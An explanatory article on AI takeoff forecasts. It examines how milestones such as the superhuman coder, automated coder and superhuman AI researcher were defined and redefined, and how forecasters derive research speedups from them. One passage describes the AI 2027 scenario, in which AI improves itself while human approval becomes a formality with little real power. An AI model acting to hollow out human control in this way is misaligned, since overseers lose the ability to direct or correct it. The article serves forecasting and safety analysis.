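# Individual-role milestones and the automation of a whole AI lab in takeoff scenarios

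## What is being automated: a task, a job, a staff or a lab?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last, and some doubt it will happen at all. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would follow once people built a machine more intelligent than themselves. In recent forecasts, takeoff happens through frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. A lab uses its models to do AI research, the research produces better models, and those take over more of the research.

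Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with researchers, forecasters and policy experts. Participants agreed that labs already use their own best models to help build the next ones, but disagreed about where this leads. Some expected rapid progress towards very advanced systems, and others expected slower progress and an early plateau. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement soon, because each camp can explain away the other's evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, a sceptic sees limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tools that engineers will soon fix.

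Most takeoff scenarios centre on software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable models. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain that this is because a lab can use a better algorithm almost at once to train its next model, whereas manufacturers need a long time to produce a better chip in quantity. They therefore considered how far AI could go with no growth in the computing power used for training. They started from a superhuman coder, an AI that does the best engineer's coding work in AI research, faster and in many copies. Their median forecast, with wide error margins, was that it would take about one year to get from there to AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. They published a revised forecasting model in December 2025.

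A takeoff of this kind would still have to run on a fixed stock of computers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, examines two resulting obstacles: the lab can run only so many experiments in parallel, and training each new generation of AI could take months. The paper concludes that both would slow progress but that acceleration is still more likely, because AI software is probably improving faster than the required research effort is growing.

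Forecasters usually name the stages of takeoff after jobs, first a coder and then a researcher. These names are convenient because everyone has some idea of what a coder does. Looking at a particular project makes it easier to judge how much of a lab's work these jobs cover.

### One project, from question to training run

A hypothetical team wants to make a language model cheaper to run. Much of the model's computing goes into attention, the operation that relates each word of a text to the others. The team suspects that a sparse version, which skips most of those comparisons, would work nearly as well. Such projects are ordinary; in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) quotes a researcher who had spent at least a month on variants of sparse attention.

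A research scientist decides which idea to test first, such as sparse attention, designs an experiment that would settle the question, and hands the plan to a research engineer. According to Owen's interviews with eight researchers, this step is vital and fairly quick. Implementation takes weeks, as the engineer rewrites the attention code and debugs it when it crashes. All eight researchers described engineering and debugging as a core part of their work, even as they became more senior.

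AI now writes much of this code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct the company's model, Claude, and review the code it writes. Another instance of Claude checks changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged into the shared codebase. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The experiment also needs text for training and a benchmark for scoring the result, and the people who collect, clean or generate these may belong to another team with its own deadlines.

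Then the engineer waits for chips. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch, the lab's current large training run takes up most of them. The other teams divide the remainder, and each gets about one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between for debugging. While the sparse-attention team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment, so little computing power is wasted. But teams have to queue, and somebody has to decide whose experiment goes first.

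Once the run starts, infrastructure staff keep the machines working while the engineer watches for problems. He passes the scores back to the scientist, who has to interpret them. If the sparse model does worse, the idea may be bad, or the code may contain an undetected error. One of Owen's interviewees said that when an AI agent reports that a new method failed, the researcher likewise cannot tell whether the method is poor or the agent made a mistake. The scientist may well send the work back to the engineer, and this can happen several times.

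An idea that survives goes on to tests at larger scales. Finally, whoever controls the lab's computing budget decides whether sparse attention goes into the next large training run. That person probably ran none of the experiments, so she relies on the results, the checks behind them, and what she knows of the people who vouch for them. A wrong decision wastes a lot of computing power, because the run will occupy most of the lab's chips for a long time.

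Other people support the project by raising money, hiring staff, buying or renting the hardware and managing the offices. Toner and colleagues place these functions outside the core of AI research and development (R&D), but note that R&D depends on them.

### Four things a forecaster can count

The smallest unit is the task, such as fixing a bug or monitoring a run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides a frontier lab's research into more than sixty tasks in six categories. Each category has inputs and outputs. Running experiments and systems, for example, might start with a benchmark and its supporting infrastructure and end with a set of results. Epoch AI's researchers rate each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

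Tasks are also the easiest unit to test. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study called *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models to work with. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

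The experimenters, however, had chosen the script, the goal and the measure of success. In the sparse-attention project, the scientist did all of that. Epoch AI raises a similar objection to the benchmarks behind many forecasts. It argues that fine-tuning a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. A list of tasks drawn from human work may also include some that AI would drop. Epoch AI's example is the memo of key takeaways, which AI systems might not need if they have other ways of communicating with one another.

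A job is a bundle of tasks and the responsibility for choosing among them. The bundle changes as people gain experience. In Anthropic's description, a new employee repairs a broken export button, a more experienced one works out why the network slows under heavy load, and the most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. All of them might have the title of engineer, so the strength of the claim that AI can do an engineer's job depends on which engineer is meant. Counting jobs also leaves out the other people each job depends on. The engineer on the sparse-attention project got a plan from the scientist, data from another team and machine time from whoever ran the queue, and an AI doing the same job would need them too.

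A lab's whole staff of one kind, such as all its engineers, is a larger unit than a job, and one capable AI is not enough to replace it. The lab needs enough copies to do all the work, the computing power to run them, and enough variety among them to cover different specialisms. Kokotajlo and Lifland include these conditions in their definition of the superhuman coder, so the milestone describes the automation of a staff even though it is named after a job. It does not cover the lab's other staff. In their main scenario, human scientists still direct the AI coders, so the code for sparse attention might be ready within minutes, but the project would then have to wait for chips and for the scientist's attention.

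The lab is the whole working company, including its people, computers, routines and decision-makers. A forecaster at this level has to consider matters that no single job description covers, such as the order of the queue, the trust between a scientist and the engineer whose results she reads, and the authority to start a large run. Whole-lab automation means that a lab's research goes on at a useful pace with no people doing, checking or directing it. This standard is strict. If AI did all the research but one executive still approved each training run, the lab would not meet it, although nearly all the human labour would have gone. A forecaster who looked only for fully automated labs would therefore miss most of the change before that point. The lab as a unit also excludes the chip makers and investors it depends on.

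Evidence for automation at this level may also come late. Toner and colleagues describe AI R&D as a ladder from engineering, through running experiments and generating ideas, to strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs and warned that data on them may stay scarce until shortly before full automation.

### Faster people and faster progress

Forecasters attach a speedup to each milestone, but they use the word for two different quantities. One is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a lab has a multiplier of 5 if it makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would have made in five weeks without it. The definition allows little added computing power in either case, so the multiplier measures only software progress.

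Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people doing the work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to Anthropic's claims about its model Mythos Preview, defines one version precisely. A lab's uplift is 4x if it would be indifferent between keeping its AI assistance and giving all of it up in exchange for its technical employees working four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Uplift could also be defined as how many times larger the staff would have to be to make up for the loss of AI, but the two measures are not interchangeable. Redwood Research considers a staff four times as large much less useful than one that works four times as fast.

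Measured uplift also depends on which tasks are counted. METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: uplift on old tasks, which people did before they had AI; uplift on new tasks, which they choose knowing that AI is available; and uplift in value. The engineer on the sparse-attention project might ask AI for an interactive chart of every past run, which he would never have made by hand because it would have taken a week. His uplift on that task is very large, but the chart barely advances the project.

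Even a true gain in labour does not pass in full into progress, because experiments need chips as well as people. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the point in both directions: researchers need machines to learn which of their ideas are good, and the machines are useless until researchers give them something worth testing. Redwood Research's rough formula for software progress multiplies labour to the power 0.55 by experiment compute, the computing power available for research experiments, to the power 0.45. If people work four times as fast with the same chips, the sums are:

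Software progress: 4^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 2.15 times as fast

All AI progress: (2/3 × 2.15) + (1/3 × 1) ≈ 1.75 times as fast

The 2.15 figure is comparable to a progress multiplier, because the 1.75 figure also includes gains from ever larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Redwood Research estimates that these gains make up a third of AI progress. The exponents are guesses, and Redwood Research finds both 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, and the reverse, somewhat plausible. Across that range, a fourfold labour uplift would speed up software progress by between about 1.5 and 2.6 times.

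Both quantities describe how fast the work goes, and a lab could have a high value for either while people still ran it. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat all research labour as automated once AI can do the job of the best human researcher, faster and in many copies, and they forecast a progress multiplier of 25 at that point. That figure accounts for scarce chips but has no separate term for reviews, hand-overs or approvals. In the sparse-attention project, those were the steps that led one person to act on another's work. Even with an AI substitute for everyone involved, a lab might still have to wait for a check that somebody trusts, or for permission to start a run. This leaves open whether a lab is automated once AI can fill every job, and whether the forecast speedup follows.

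## What are the milestones in takeoff scenarios, and how were they redefined?

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, based its forecasts on a sequence of milestones and has since redefined all of them. Each new definition changes which work AI does and which work people keep, so whether AI has reached a milestone depends on which definition is used.

### The ladder of April 2025

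Kokotajlo and Lifland began with the superhuman coder (SC). A lab has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the lab's top coder. Only the time to finish a task counts, so the agents need not think or type 30 times as fast. Coding here means building experiments, not thinking them up or ranking them. The agents must also be versatile enough to outpace other top coders with different skills by the same factor.

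A hypothetical lab with 200 researchers would have to be able to run 6,000 agents at once, each doing in a day what takes the best coder a month. Together, the agents would complete as many tasks as 180,000 copies of that coder, far more than the staff they replaced could.

The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). It has to meet the same conditions for speed, numbers and range, but for the whole job of the best human AI researcher, including choosing experiments.

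Kokotajlo and Lifland defined the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) using the gap between the median researcher and the best one in a lab, measured in doublings of the value of their work. The SIAR must exceed the best researcher by twice that gap. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, the gap is two doublings, so the SIAR's work must be worth four doublings more than the best researcher's, or 16 times as much. The conditions for speed and numbers still apply.

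The artificial superintelligence (ASI) milestone applies the same measure to every cognitive task, comparing AI with the best and the median professional in a whole field instead of the staff of one company. It is the only one of the four milestones that would cover the work of a lab's managers, lawyers and fundraisers, since the other three concern only AI research.

### Why coding comes before research taste

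Kokotajlo and Lifland divide AI research into experiment implementation (coding, running and monitoring experiments) and experiment selection (coming up with ideas, ranking them and working out what the results imply). They expected AI to master implementation first because developers have plenty of existing code to train on and can easily generate more practice material. Code can also be checked with tests, while judging whether a piece of research has made a substantial contribution to its field is much harder. They also pointed out that AI systems in early 2025 already helped more with coding than with choosing experiments.

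Since coding is part of AI research, a superhuman coder (SC) cannot arrive after a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), but Kokotajlo and Lifland were less sure how large the gap between them would be. The two could arrive together if coding turned out to be the last skill AI lacked. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, or very close to one, at 15%. People are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and great engineers and great scientists may plan and notice dead ends in much the same way, differing mainly in what they know.

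They gave another 55% to the possibility that AI would lack research skills only because its training had not taught them. Developers would then have to build better exercises. One of their examples is asking a model whose training data ends six months ago to predict the most promising research breakthroughs since then. It is hard to know which answers to reward, although they note that some coding goals, such as writing clean code that captures what a scientist intended, are also hard to grade. They gave the remaining 30% to a deeper obstacle that would require new science. Research might depend on learning from very few examples in a way that engineering does not.

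The group later called the second set of skills "research taste". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland includes setting a lab's overall research direction in this. He says that a lab with unlimited coding labour would still be short of chips and would be no better at choosing which experiments to run on them. Better taste gets more value out of each experiment, so he expects that a very fast takeoff would come mostly from taste.

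### December 2025: from super-performance to replacement

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a revised forecasting model, replaced the superhuman coder (SC) with the automated coder (AC) as the main coding milestone. An AC can take the place of "the project's entire coding staff". An AI qualifies if the lab of December 2025 would move as fast with the AI and no human coders as it would with its human coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the lab's computing power.

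This change corrected a fault in the older milestone. Under the SC definition, a lab could have replaced all its engineers without losing any speed and still have been far from the milestone, because it had too few agents or they were not 30 times as fast. AC requires only replacement, so the hypothetical lab with 200 researchers would reach it once its agents matched its existing coders, whether that took 50 agents or 5,000.

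The test compares AI working alone with people working alone, while real labs use both. Engineers working with an AC might well do better than the AC alone, so a lab could pass the milestone and keep every engineer, and an outsider watching for layoffs would miss it.

The AI Futures Project relaxed SAR in a similar way. A SAR no longer has to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as the best researchers, only as productive. The new definition also has separate requirements for coding and research taste. A SAR must qualify as an AC and, using 1% of the lab's computing power, give the lab as much research taste as it would have if all its researchers were as skilled as the best. The computing allowance for coding is larger because people currently spend more labour on coding than on thinking up and choosing experiments.

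The AI Futures Project describes SAR as AI that makes all human researchers obsolete, but the working definition covers only coding and research taste. Neither skill clearly includes persuading another team to give up its place in the queue for chips, or vouching for a colleague's results. If that work matters, a lab could have a SAR and still need some of its human researchers.

The SIAR got a new ruler. The AI Futures Project now imagines drawing an endless supply of researchers from whatever process produced the lab's staff, finds where the AI would rank among them, and converts the rank into standard deviations, a measure of distance from the middle of a group. The rule is:

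SIAR = best researcher + 2 × (best researcher − median researcher)

Suppose the best researcher is 2.5 standard deviations above the median, a level that about one person in 160 reaches. The SIAR is then 2.5 + (2 × 2.5) = 7.5 standard deviations above the median, a level that only about one person in 30 trillion would reach. The new measure avoids having to put a value on each researcher's work, which is hard to do. But nobody has ever met a researcher at 7.5 standard deviations, so it is unclear how anyone would recognise an AI at that level.

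The AI Futures Project also added a milestone for general ability, the top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the working definition, a TED-AI with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all of these jobs at once, because there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. The three months make the milestone easier to meet, since they leave time to rearrange the work around the AI.

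ASI must now do the same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional. The AI Futures Project noticed that this bar would vary between professions, depending on how many people enter each one and how able they are. It therefore defines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, had trained for the job.

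### 2026: what would a company rather give up?

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition still compares AI without engineers to engineers without AI, but it now frames the comparison as a decision a manager can imagine facing. It also covers more than coding output, because a company that dismissed its engineers would lose their planning, their code reviews and the help they give to colleagues.

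However, the short version leaves out the fixed date in the December test, which used the human staff of 2025 as its standard. A company facing the choice in 2028 would be thinking about engineers who had spent years supervising agents and now worked on AI-written code. It might refuse to give up AI mainly because going back would be disruptive. That would show how much the company depended on AI without showing that AI could do the engineers' work.

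In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) redefined SAR in the same form in November. It is now roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The December definition used the lab's own top researcher as the standard, so the standard was lower for a lab with weak staff. The new wording fixes that problem and makes SAR much harder to reach than AC, which compares AI only with the company's existing engineers. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI more broadly than before, as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

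A company makes both choices, so somebody is still in charge of the company. The table shows how the work divides at each milestone under a literal reading of the definitions.

| Milestone | Work AI can do without people | Work the definition leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| SC, AC | Building, running and monitoring experiments | Ideas, choice of experiments, interpretation, research direction |
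| SAR | All of the above, and research taste | Budgets, approvals, hiring, fundraising, legal work |
| SIAR | The same as SAR, far better than the best researcher | The same as for SAR |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive work, at the level of top experts | Physical work, formal authority |
| ASI | Virtually all cognitive work, far above the best humans | Physical work, formal authority |

Formal authority appears even in the last row because the milestones describe what AI can do, not whether people let it act without permission. In Lifland's account of the plot of *AI 2027* in the AXRP interview, AI is already improving itself when a committee of company and government figures votes on whether to slow down. In the ending where they carry on, people may still be supposed to approve things in 2030, but they have little real power. A lab could therefore reach the last milestone and still,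 at least formally, fall short of whole-lab automation.

### OpenAI's levels and targets

OpenAI has published no definitions as detailed as these, but its first ladder was the only one to end with an organisation. PYMNTS dates its presentation to staff to 9 July 2024. According to PYMNTS and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), both drawing on reports by Bloomberg, the levels were:

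1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate.
3. Agents, which can spend several days acting for a user.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. The reported wording of the fifth level gives no way to test for it, though this seems to be the level that a forecaster of whole-lab automation needs. The organisation could be a shop with five employees or OpenAI itself, and there is no condition on speed, cost or the number of people who may remain. Axios pointed out that none of the levels refers to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction, and suspected that AI companies were replacing one vague term with several.

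In October 2025 OpenAI set two dated targets, this time named after jobs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as aiming for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". The Decoder reported that the intern was meant to speed up human researchers significantly and that the later system would run research projects independently. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took this to mean doing original research from start to finish.

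Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific in March 2026. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, he describes the intern as a system to which people can delegate tasks that would take a person a few days. For 2028 he expects something like "a whole research lab in a data center", with people still in charge and setting the goals. He thinks data centres might later do the work of entire corporations such as OpenAI or Google, with only a handful of people involved. Although the target is named after a job, Pachocki has a whole lab in mind, and later something like the fifth level of 2024.

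OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the first target. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's report on its own research staff, defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the target. The definition is also easy to satisfy, because it does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

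OpenAI published a second report on the subject, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the report found that agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours without human help. This is consistent with the September announcement, since an intern works under direction and may need correcting, but it shows how far the intern is from an AC, which would have to keep a lab's coding going with no human coders. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly describes the system as a layer that carries out work around human researchers, who decide what needs doing. OpenAI agrees that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

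OpenAI has kept March 2028 as the date for its automated researcher, which it now expects to work under human supervision. It has not said whether this researcher should match a median employee or the best one, or how many copies the company should be able to run. A system that competently carried out whole projects for a supervisor would fit the description, even if a company would still prefer the world's best human team to a thousand copies of it. OpenAI could therefore meet this target well before anyone reaches SAR.

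## How do forecasters turn a milestone into a research speedup?

A takeoff forecast needs to include both what AI can do at each milestone and how much faster research would then go. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland gave each milestone a progress multiplier: 5 for the superhuman coder (SC), 25 for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), 250 for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and 2,000 for artificial superintelligence (ASI). They openly based these figures on small surveys, rough arithmetic and guesses, because they had no such systems to measure.

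Each multiplier uses a lab without AI as its baseline. The forecasters assumed this lab would have the staff that a leading company would have if hiring continued on trend. A company's actual staff would be a poor baseline because the multiplier would jump whenever the company laid people off, even if its AI had not changed.

### The superhuman coder: 5

Because SC agents are both faster and more numerous than human coders, Kokotajlo and Lifland took coding as a whole to go about 100 times as fast. Research would speed up much less, since its other steps would take as long as before. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time:

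New duration: 0.5 + (0.5 ÷ 100) = 0.505 of the old one

The project goes only about twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law, the rule that the gain from speeding up part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. To get from a twofold speedup to a fivefold one, Kokotajlo and Lifland had to assume that the lab would use its chips differently once code was easy to produce. They estimated five effects. The midpoints below are geometric (the square root of the product of the low and high figures), which suits quantities that multiply.

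| Effect of having SCs | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Focusing chips on one project | 1.5 to 3 | 2.12 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Wasting less computing power | 1.2 to 2 | 1.55 |
| Running fancier experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.28 |
| Losing diversity among coders | 0.8 to 1 | 0.89 |

The largest gain comes from focusing a lab's experiment chips on its most valuable team. If a lab today gave that team all the chips instead of 20%, the team might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit mostly idle while its engineers wrote code. With SCs, the next experiment would be ready soon after the last one ended, so the team might work about five times as fast.

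The lab could also favour projects that need few chips, such as writing elaborate software around an existing model. SCs would waste less computing power by checking each experiment for bugs before it started and stopping it once the result was clear. In 2025, even medium-sized experiments often ran overnight with nobody watching. Because code would take little effort to write, experiments could also test more variables at once. However, SCs are copies of one another and may all miss problems that a colleague with a different background would notice.

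Multiplying the midpoints gives the total:

2.12 × 1.55 × 1.55 × 1.28 × 0.89 ≈ 5.8

Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, which follows if the five effects vary independently. But they may not, since a severe chip shortage, for instance, could lower several of them together. The total would be 1.9 if all five were at the bottom of their ranges and 18 if all were at the top.

They rounded 5.8 down to 5 because there might be bottlenecks that nobody had thought of, and because extending the same method gave an implausibly high figure for the SAR. They also had reasons to go higher, since SCs would help a little with choosing experiments and could build richer training exercises for the next model.

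### The superhuman AI researcher: 417, 26 or 24

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected the leading lab in 2027 to have enough chips to run about 200,000 copies of a SAR, which they considered equivalent to 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans. They estimated the resulting speedup in three ways.

| Method | Multiplier | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Listing separate effects, as for the SC | 417 | 130 to 1,900 |
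| Building up from a simple hypothetical | 26 | 8 to 139 |
| Asking lab employees directly | 24 | 5 to 112 |

In the list-of-effects method, the forecasters started with the SC's multiplier of 5 and added further gains. The largest came from research taste, with a factor of 2 to 8 for having far more minds on each decision and 1.5 to 5 for having better ones. They set the result aside because it felt too high and they trusted the other two methods more.

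Some evidence supported that suspicion. The employees in the direct survey had also estimated several separate effects, and their answers typically multiplied to 14. When the interviewer asked them for the overall speedup, they typically said about 5. People may count the same gain twice when they estimate effects one at a time. For example, a lab that stops a bad experiment early saves less from having made that experiment smaller. This casts doubt on the SC's multiplier too, since it rests on a list of separate effects and no survey checked it. If that list were inflated in the same proportion, the multiplier would fall from 5.8 to about 2.

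The hypothetical begins with a lab that replaces every researcher and engineer with a digital copy who works 30 times as fast. The chips are no faster, so each copy has only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of its own working time. To find out how much that would hurt, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls of machine-learning researchers:

- A Twitter poll with 185 responses asked how much faster the respondent's research would go with ten times as much compute. The median answer lay between 1.2 and 2 times, towards the upper end.
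- A Slack poll of six AI safety researchers asked the same question, and the median was 1.18 times. It also asked how much slower their research would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 0.6 of the current pace, and individual answers ran from 0.2 to 1.

The hypothetical depends on the last of these answers, which came from six people. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered it from 0.6 to 0.4, since research at a frontier lab probably needs more compute than the respondents' work did. They then extended it from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth and got 0.22:

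30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

The formula they give for this extension, 0.4 to the power log₁₀ 30, actually comes to 0.26, which makes the speedup nearly 8. The choice of 0.4 matters much more, since the poll's median of 0.6 would give a speedup of about 14 and its lowest answer of 0.2 would give about 3. Lifland also wanted to raise the 7 to about 10 because AI does not sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it.

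The real SARs would also be 30 times as numerous as the staff they replaced. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would bring only a 3x gain, with a range of 1.5x to 6x, because many workers would share the same chips. The extra workers could still think harder about each experiment and its results, and pursue theory and other work that needs little compute.

Every SAR would also be as good as the lab's best researcher. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everybody at their company were as good as its best researcher or engineer, rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the replies. A real lab already has some excellent people, so they credited SARs with the square root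 of 6.25, or 2.5, which is half of the gain in multiplicative terms.

Finally, they made a cut for sameness. They thought it might matter a lot and "wildly" guessed that it would multiply the pace by something between about a quarter and 0.95. The midpoint is about a half:

7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5 ≈ 26

At the two ends of that guess, the total would be about 13 or 50.

The direct survey came from an earlier report, which surveyed five current or former employees of frontier labs in March 2024. They imagined that compute kept growing as usual, but that their company had 30 AI copies of each person, working 30 times as fast. They estimated that AI capabilities would then progress about 1.5 to 20 times as fast as they currently do, with a typical answer of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the typical answer to get the speedup of software alone, because roughly half of current progress comes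 from larger training runs. They then multiplied by 2.5 because SARs would match the best employee instead of copying everyone. This gives a speedup of about 25 times, and their simulation gave 24.

They were surprised that the two results were so close. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures contain the same 2.5, which came from eight people. The figure of 24 also isn't reduced to account for similarity among SARs, although they would mostly be copies of one another. Applying the reduction from the other method would lower it to about 12.

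For the two highest milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on the eight-person survey again. The respondents thought that differences in research taste alone would make a company with only its best people go 3.25 times as fast as one with only median people. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25 × 3.25 is about 10, so they multiplied the SAR's speedup of 25 by 10 to get 250. They judged the step to ASI to be somewhat larger but expected diminishing returns, so they multiplied by another 8 to get 2,000. Both figures assume that the gap between good and excellent people continues at the same rate far beyond any human, where the respondents had no experience.

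### From human-only years to a date

To turn a multiplier into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how much work remains. Kokotajlo and Lifland measured that work in human-only years, the time a step would take if people alone did the research on a fixed stock of computers. For the step from SC to SAR, they expected people to need about two years if the AI lacked only some new training exercises, and about five if those exercises also took much more compute or if the obstacle was scientific. Across these cases, their median estimate was four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10.

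With a constant multiplier of 5, four human-only years would take 0.8 calendar years. But the AI improves along the way, so the forecasters raised the multiplier smoothly from 5 to 25 over the step. The first human-only year then takes about 60 days and the fourth about 18, and all four take nearly five months. The forecasters' published median is slightly shorter because it includes the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

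| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 (15% chance of 0) | 5 rising to 25 | 0.3 |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 rising to 250 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 rising to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The 19 years come from assuming diminishing returns, with each doubling of total past research improving the AI by the same amount. The estimate assumes 10 years of accumulated research for an AI as good as the lab's median researcher and 5 more for a SAR, so the total grows by half, from 10 to 15. The next step is twice as large, so the total has to grow by half two more times, from 15 to 22.5 and then to about 34, which takes 19 years. The result is very sensitive to these assumptions. If the earlier step had needed 10 years instead of 5, this one would need 60.

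Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the published ranges also leave out uncertainty about the multipliers. That uncertainty is large. Work that would take humans alone four years would take more than nine months with the lower ends of their multiplier ranges (3.4 for an SC and 8 for a SAR), but less than two months with the upper ends (10 and 139). Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected the step to take 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

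In the AXRP interview, Lifland calls human-only years the biggest weakness of the method because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. He defends the division itself because the people and the AI face the same remaining problems. By contrast, the companion forecast of when an SC would arrive treated a twofold speedup as doubling the rate of progress indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder as research advances. Lifland says that Peter Johnson, an outside reader, helped him find faults in that forecast, and that he made further changes after a critique by the blogger titotal, although he thought titotal was too dismissive of this kind of modelling.

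### The model of December 2025

When the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts, it stopped assigning a multiplier to each milestone. Its new model calculates the speedup from three inputs, which are coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. A simulated lab goes round the following loop:

1. People and AI agents write code. AI takes over more of the coding tasks as it becomes more capable.
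2. The coding labour and the chips together determine how many experiments the lab can run.
3. Research taste determines how much the lab gains from each experiment. Taste that is five times as good makes the same chips five times as productive.
4. The results add to a stock of research, which makes the software more efficient. Each further gain needs a larger addition to the stock.
5. Better software and larger training runs produce more capable AI, which improves the coding and the taste.

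The model limits how much coders can contribute without more chips. A hundred times as many coders contribute about as much as the original coders working ten times as fast. Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times if research taste and chips stayed the same.

Taste has no such early limit, so whether takeoff speeds itself up depends mainly on whether taste improves fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of research. With Lifland's median settings, a tenfold gain in software efficiency brings enough additional taste to multiply research effort by 1.8, but the next tenfold gain needs about 2.1 times as much accumulated research. Better taste alone therefore doesn't keep up, and each doubling of the speedup takes 20% longer than the last. In the April 2025 forecast, each doubling took only about 70% as long as the one before.

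In 38% of the simulations with Lifland's settings, better taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the old forecast. Unlike the old model, this one also adds new chips over time, so the lab can still speed up when better taste isn't enough on its own.

The evidence for these settings is uneven. The AI Futures Project estimated how fast research gets harder by fitting the model to AI progress since the 2010s. For the gap between median and top researchers, it again relied on surveys. It inferred how quickly AI would cross that gap from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other fields. Lifland considers the speed of that crossing the most important number for a fast takeoff, but said in the AXRP interview that nobody had publicly studied it. Later in August 2026 he raised his estimate slightly because of a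 forthcoming evaluation, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a revision of the model (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

### Objections to the speedups

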